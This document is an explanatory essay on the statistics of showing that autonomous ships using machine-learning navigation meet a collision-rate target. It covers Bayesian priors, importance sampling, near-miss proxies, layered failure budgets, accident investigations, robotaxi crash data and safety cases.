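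Even the 5.3% holds only if the 55 scenarios are a random sample of what the ship will meet in service. DNV's scenarios are a fixed set that covers different types of encounter, so they give awkward cases more weight than ordinary traffic does. This could make the software look worse than it is, but developers who know the scenarios can also tune their software to them. Running the same scenarios again would not help, because a program with frozen weights would produce the same results.

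Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, find the same weakness in test images, which they say rarely match the operational profile (the probability of each possible input in service). Their method weights the evidence by this profile and accounts for how easily small changes to an image alter its label. Weighting could correct a benchmark's excess of difficult encounters, but only if someone knows how common each kind of encounter is at sea.

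Benchmarks are more useful for rejecting software than for approving it, because one clear failure in an ordinary crossing is enough to stop an approval. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an argument that scenario tests for cars need a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and how much risk remains.

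### Evidence from before the voyage

The figure of 3,000 ship-years is for a ship that nobody knows anything about before testing. In practice, an approver will have seen its design, its simulator results and the checks on its backup systems. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The approver then updates those probabilities as test results arrive.

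With few or no failures, the result of Bayesian inference depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who has to specify a complete prior will include assumptions that nobody can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for a complete prior by using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering goal". Among the priors consistent with this statement, the method then finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

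Let θ be the assessor's confidence, ε the engineering goal and p the limit to be shown. If there are no failures, the least favourable prior puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. After n clean ship-years, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Suppose the designers of the cargo ship aimed for 0.00001 collisions a year, a hundredth of the limit of 0.001. The table shows the collision-free record they need for 95% confidence that the ship meets the limit.

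| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Collision-free ship-years | Years for ten ships |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 755 | 76 |
| 50% | 2,970 | 297 |
| 10% | 5,190 | 519 |

For cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues found that 90% prior confidence reduced the required testing from 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% raised it to 476 million. Strong evidence from before the voyage can therefore replace about three quarters of the testing. The requirement depends heavily on the prior confidence, since 95% would make testing unnecessary.

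A confidence of 90% seems hard to justify for a ship today. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that confidence might come from simple, verifiable safety systems that do not use machine learning, and from the record of earlier systems that passed similar checks. A simple controller that stops the ship could be one such safety system. But if it relies on a camera network to detect the obstacle, verifying the controller gives little assurance that the ship will detect the diver's flag. Autonomous merchant ships also have almost no earlier systems to compare with. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineering mailing list, one of the researchers acknowledges that strong claims "remain hard to prove" even with this method.

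The method also requires much more operating time if a fleet has an accident. With 90% prior confidence, one collision would raise the cargo ships' requirement from 755 ship-years to at least 5,400, more than the 4,700 of the ordinary calculation. Ships that met the goal would almost never collide, so a collision is strong evidence that this is one of the 10% of cases in which the designers were wrong. A company with ten ships that wanted to continue the test after a collision would need several centuries to meet the requirement.

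### Simulating rare events more often than they occur

A simulator can produce rare encounters more often than they occur at sea, and importance sampling corrects for the difference. If an encounter x has probability p(x) in service and q(x) in the simulator, each failure in that encounter counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. The average over all runs estimates the failure rate in service.

The earlier combination of night, heavy rain, a small unlit craft and a blocked escape to starboard occurs in 1 of 160,000 encounters if the four conditions are independent. If the software mishandles 30% of these encounters and no others, ordinary simulation would need about 53 million runs to produce 100 failures. Simulating only this combination would take about 333 runs. Each failure is then weighted by 1/160,000, which gives an estimate of one failure in about 533,000 encounters.

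Falsification also finds failures quickly, but the optimizer selects encounters for their difficulty rather than sampling them with known probabilities, so its results can't be weighted to give a failure rate. The compliance figures that Müller and colleagues measured in scenarios found by such a search therefore can't be used in a failure budget.

The weakness of importance sampling is that p(x) comes from the analyst's model of traffic. Suppose small unlit craft head for harbour when rain begins, so that they are ten times as common in heavy rain as the model assumes. Encounters with unlit craft in heavy rain then make up 1 in 16,000 of all encounters, and the estimate is ten times too low. More runs would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically depend on validated models or detailed data.

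A situation missing from the simulator adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is at sea. The same applies to failures that begin in a sensor the simulator does not imitate, such as mistaking a reflection for an obstacle. An analyst could use the Good-Turing estimate to allow for unseen kinds of encounter, but would have to guess how often the software mishandles them.

### Near-misses as a proxy

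Near-misses are much more common than collisions, so a fleet can measure their rate sooner. Suppose that a near-miss is an unplanned pass within 0.1 nautical miles, and that crewed ships on the same route have 1,000 near-misses for every collision. A target of 0.001 collisions per ship-year then corresponds to one near-miss per ship-year. If ten ships have four near-misses between them in a year, the 95% upper limit is 0.92 near-misses per ship-year, so the fleet needs one year of data, instead of 300, to show that it meets the target.

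But the ratio of 1,000 to 1 comes from crewed ships, and software may have a different one. An officer who notices a danger late usually still turns, resulting in a near-miss, whereas software that has not detected an object does not turn. If software had only 100 near-misses for every collision, the same four near-misses would be consistent with 0.0092 collisions a year, nine times the target. Nobody can measure the ratio for software until it has had several collisions.

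The system's own log may also omit the worst cases. When the system labels the diver's flag a buoy, it records a normal pass at 50 metres. A company can compare the log with recorded video, but only if someone watches the video or runs a different detector on it.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue against using another proxy, a decline in human takeovers, to support safety claims for cars. Operators may take over less often because the software has improved or because they have come to trust it too much.

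Reports from other mariners can fill some gaps. CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme, encourages mariners to report uncrewed vessels that depart from COLREG. Its *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes an uncrewed craft and its support vessel leaving a fuelling jetty as many sailing boats entered the harbour. Neither could manoeuvre safely in the crowd. Such reports reveal problems that a company may not have noticed, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many encounters passed without trouble or how many near misses went unreported. If a campaign persuaded more skippers to report, the same vessels would look more dangerous even if their behaviour had not changed.

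### Measuring each layer separately

The failure budget is a product of several rates, most of which are far higher than the collision rate and therefore easier to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1.4% of errors, the developer needs 213 errors, all of them caught, because 0.986^213 ≈ 0.05. The cargo ship mishandles three exceptional situations a year, so the test takes 71 ship-years, or about seven years with ten ships. If the monitor misses one error, the test needs about 340 errors and 113 ship-years.

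Including the ten errors a year in ordinary encounters would shorten the test to 16 ship-years. But only about 49 of the 213 errors would then come from exceptional situations, which matter most. Even if none of those 49 were missed, the miss rate in such situations could still be 6%.

The fallback is easier to test because the company can hold drills. It needs 149 tests without a failure to show a failure rate of at most 2%. False alarms also count as tests, since each one triggers the fallback. With the middle alarm threshold, one ship would have enough false alarms in about 16 months, though nearly all would come from ordinary encounters.

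Salako and Muhammad explain how to count the errors of a monitor in a car. When the monitor does not intervene, later events usually show whether it should have. An intervention changes those events, so a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. The assessor has to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, and the simulation may be wrong.

Salako and Muhammad give the example of a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were dangerous. They show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. The detailed log can also mislead, because two misses are very few among 50,000 decisions, but if only 20 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 10% of the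 dangers.

The developer can multiply the layers' measured failure rates only if each layer performs as well in the situations that reach it as it did in its own test. Suppose the operator who serves as the fallback fails in 2% of drills. At sea, the alarms that matter come from objects the software has mislabelled, and an operator who sees the wrong label on the display fails to correct the error 20% of the time. Even if the monitor misses only 1.4% of errors, the ship then has 0.0063 collisions a year, which is six times the target, and both layers will have passed their tests.

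Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to combining separately written versions of a program. At very low failure rates, an experiment to show that the versions fail independently would take about as long as the test it was supposed to replace. The budget also includes the share of uncorrected errors that end in a collision, set at 1%. A company cannot ethically measure this share by experiment, so it has to come from traffic records or simulation.

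### Updates and changing traffic

Most of these methods need years of data on a ship that stays the same. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. If ten ships receive an update every month, each version sails for less than one ship-year. Even if a version has no collisions in that time, the upper limit on its collision rate is 3.6 per ship per year.

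An update usually improves software, so ignoring the old version's record entirely seems wasteful. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much of that record carries over for a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. With 99% confidence, the new version must drive another 19 million miles. With 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, over twice as many as the first version. Developers therefore have a strong reason to compare versions carefully, for instance by running each new one on every recorded encounter. This can still miss differences that appear only in situations that were never recorded, as with the two networks that gave different results for long towing cables.

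The same calculation applies when a system moves to a new city or a ship moves to a new route. Traffic can also change on the same route. A new wind farm brings crew boats and survey craft, and a fishing fleet may follow its catch into the shipping lane. Such changes can double the number of exceptional encounters, and therefore the collision rate in the failure budget. If a company keeps sorting and counting encounters after approval, it can detect this increase much sooner than a change in collisions.

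### Accidents and time at sea

The accident investigations published so far involve small uncrewed craft. On 10 August 2024, a research vessel less than five metres long collided with a 45-foot pleasure boat on Lake Erie. In a first notice, NOAA (2024), the US agency that operated the research vessel, reported that the two vessels came ashore still stuck together. One person had a minor injury. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings that the US National Transportation Safety Board released in October 2026.

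The research vessel was holding its position automatically. It could return to set points when it drifted, but it could not assess traffic or avoid it. Only about 30 centimetres of its hull showed above the water, it had no sound signal, and the remote pilot's monitoring was too passive for the conditions. The board concluded that the vessel effectively had no proper lookout. The board recommended national standards for such craft, tests against the traffic they are likely to meet, and remote monitoring suited to each vessel's actual autonomy.

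On 19 September 2025, a 22-metre crew boat and the *X18*, a 4.6-metre uncrewed survey craft, collided in a wind farm off the English coast. The *X18* sank, and nobody was hurt. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) records clear skies and a low sun but does not yet give causes. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* appears to describe the same accident. In that account, the crew boat was heading into the sun's reflection and its crew did not see the low craft.

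SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes a different kind of failure, in which people overrode apparently sound limits. Under commercial pressure, the operators of an uncrewed survey vessel extended its mission beyond its planned limits and into worsening weather, and the vessel capsized on its way home.

None of these accounts shows learned software misjudging an encounter. But they are relevant to the failure budget's assumption that the other vessel usually gets out of the way. That depends on its crew seeing the danger, and a cargo ship is much easier to see than a craft that barely rises above the waves.

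Calculating an accident rate also requires the total time that all similar vessels spent at sea. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that six wind- and solar-powered craft, each 33 feet long, operated on the Great Lakes between April and November 2026. That is at most about four vessel-years, so even a record without collisions would show only that their collision rate was below about 0.75 per vessel-year. The four merchant ships in Japan's trials would have to sail for 750 years to reach 3,000 ship-years.

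### What robotaxis can and cannot settle

Robotaxis have far more exposure. By 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode and been in 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an analysis that found the cars might have fewer property-damage-only crashes than human drivers, but had driven too little to compare injuries or deaths. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since published crash data for about 127 million miles driven without a person at the wheel up to September 2025. It reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it estimates human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities.

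A difference that large over that distance is very unlikely to be luck, but deaths are too rare to support the same confidence. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 25% chance of being involved in none. It takes far fewer miles to support a claim about injuries than one about deaths. An assessor who infers the risk of death from injury data is using a proxy, as with near-misses at sea.

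More miles would reduce that uncertainty but not the others. The total combines many software versions and several cities, and the comparison depends on Waymo's estimate of the human rate on those streets. A good average is also weak evidence of how the cars handle a situation they have encountered at most once.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, according to the rates that Kalra and Paddock use, so a few million miles are enough to measure the injury rate. For ships, only near-misses are common enough to serve the same purpose, which is a good reason to record them independently of the navigation system. The robotaxi data show how much driving it took to establish one limited claim about vehicles that can stop within seconds, but they do not show that learned software is safe at sea.

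### Safety cases and their critics

No single measurement can show that the target is met, so many engineers prefer to present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues note that the UK requires safety cases for nuclear energy. Barker and colleagues regard them as the foundation for ships too, and present their adapted safety standard as a way to supply the evidence about learned components.

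Some versions of the method also require "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. Part of a case for the cargo ship might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The ship has at most 10 exceptional encounters a year | Sorted encounter logs | People used categories that were too broad |
| The monitor misses at most 1.4% of errors | 213 errors, all caught | Most came from ordinary encounters |
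| The fallback fails in at most 2% of alerted cases | 149 drills without a failure | Operators knew that a drill was coming |
| The ship stays a mile away from divers | Charted dive sites and planned routes | Divers also use uncharted sites |

The last claim has an advantage over the failure budget because it needs no failure rate for the camera network. An approver also knows exactly what to check. If divers use other sites, the company has to add another protection, such as the command filter that does not use labels.

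The best-known criticism of safety cases came after a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Charles Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers in the aircraft's design. The people who prepared the safety case had already assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

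Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, objected more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. Defeaters are a partial answer, but a company has little incentive to write down strong ones about its own ship. An approver could give that job to an independent team, which would also run its own falsification search and choose its own unfamiliar objects.

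A safety case can also cover only the coming months instead of the vehicle's whole life. Salako and Muhammad describe such a proposal for cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which an approver permits a limited period of operation, and safe operation during that period helps to justify the next. This would make the cargo ship's case easier to support, but by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, 50 ship-years without a collision would by themselves justify only 98% confidence that the next ship-year will be free of collisions. The remaining 2% is ten times the ship's allowance, so the approver would still have to rely mostly on other evidence.
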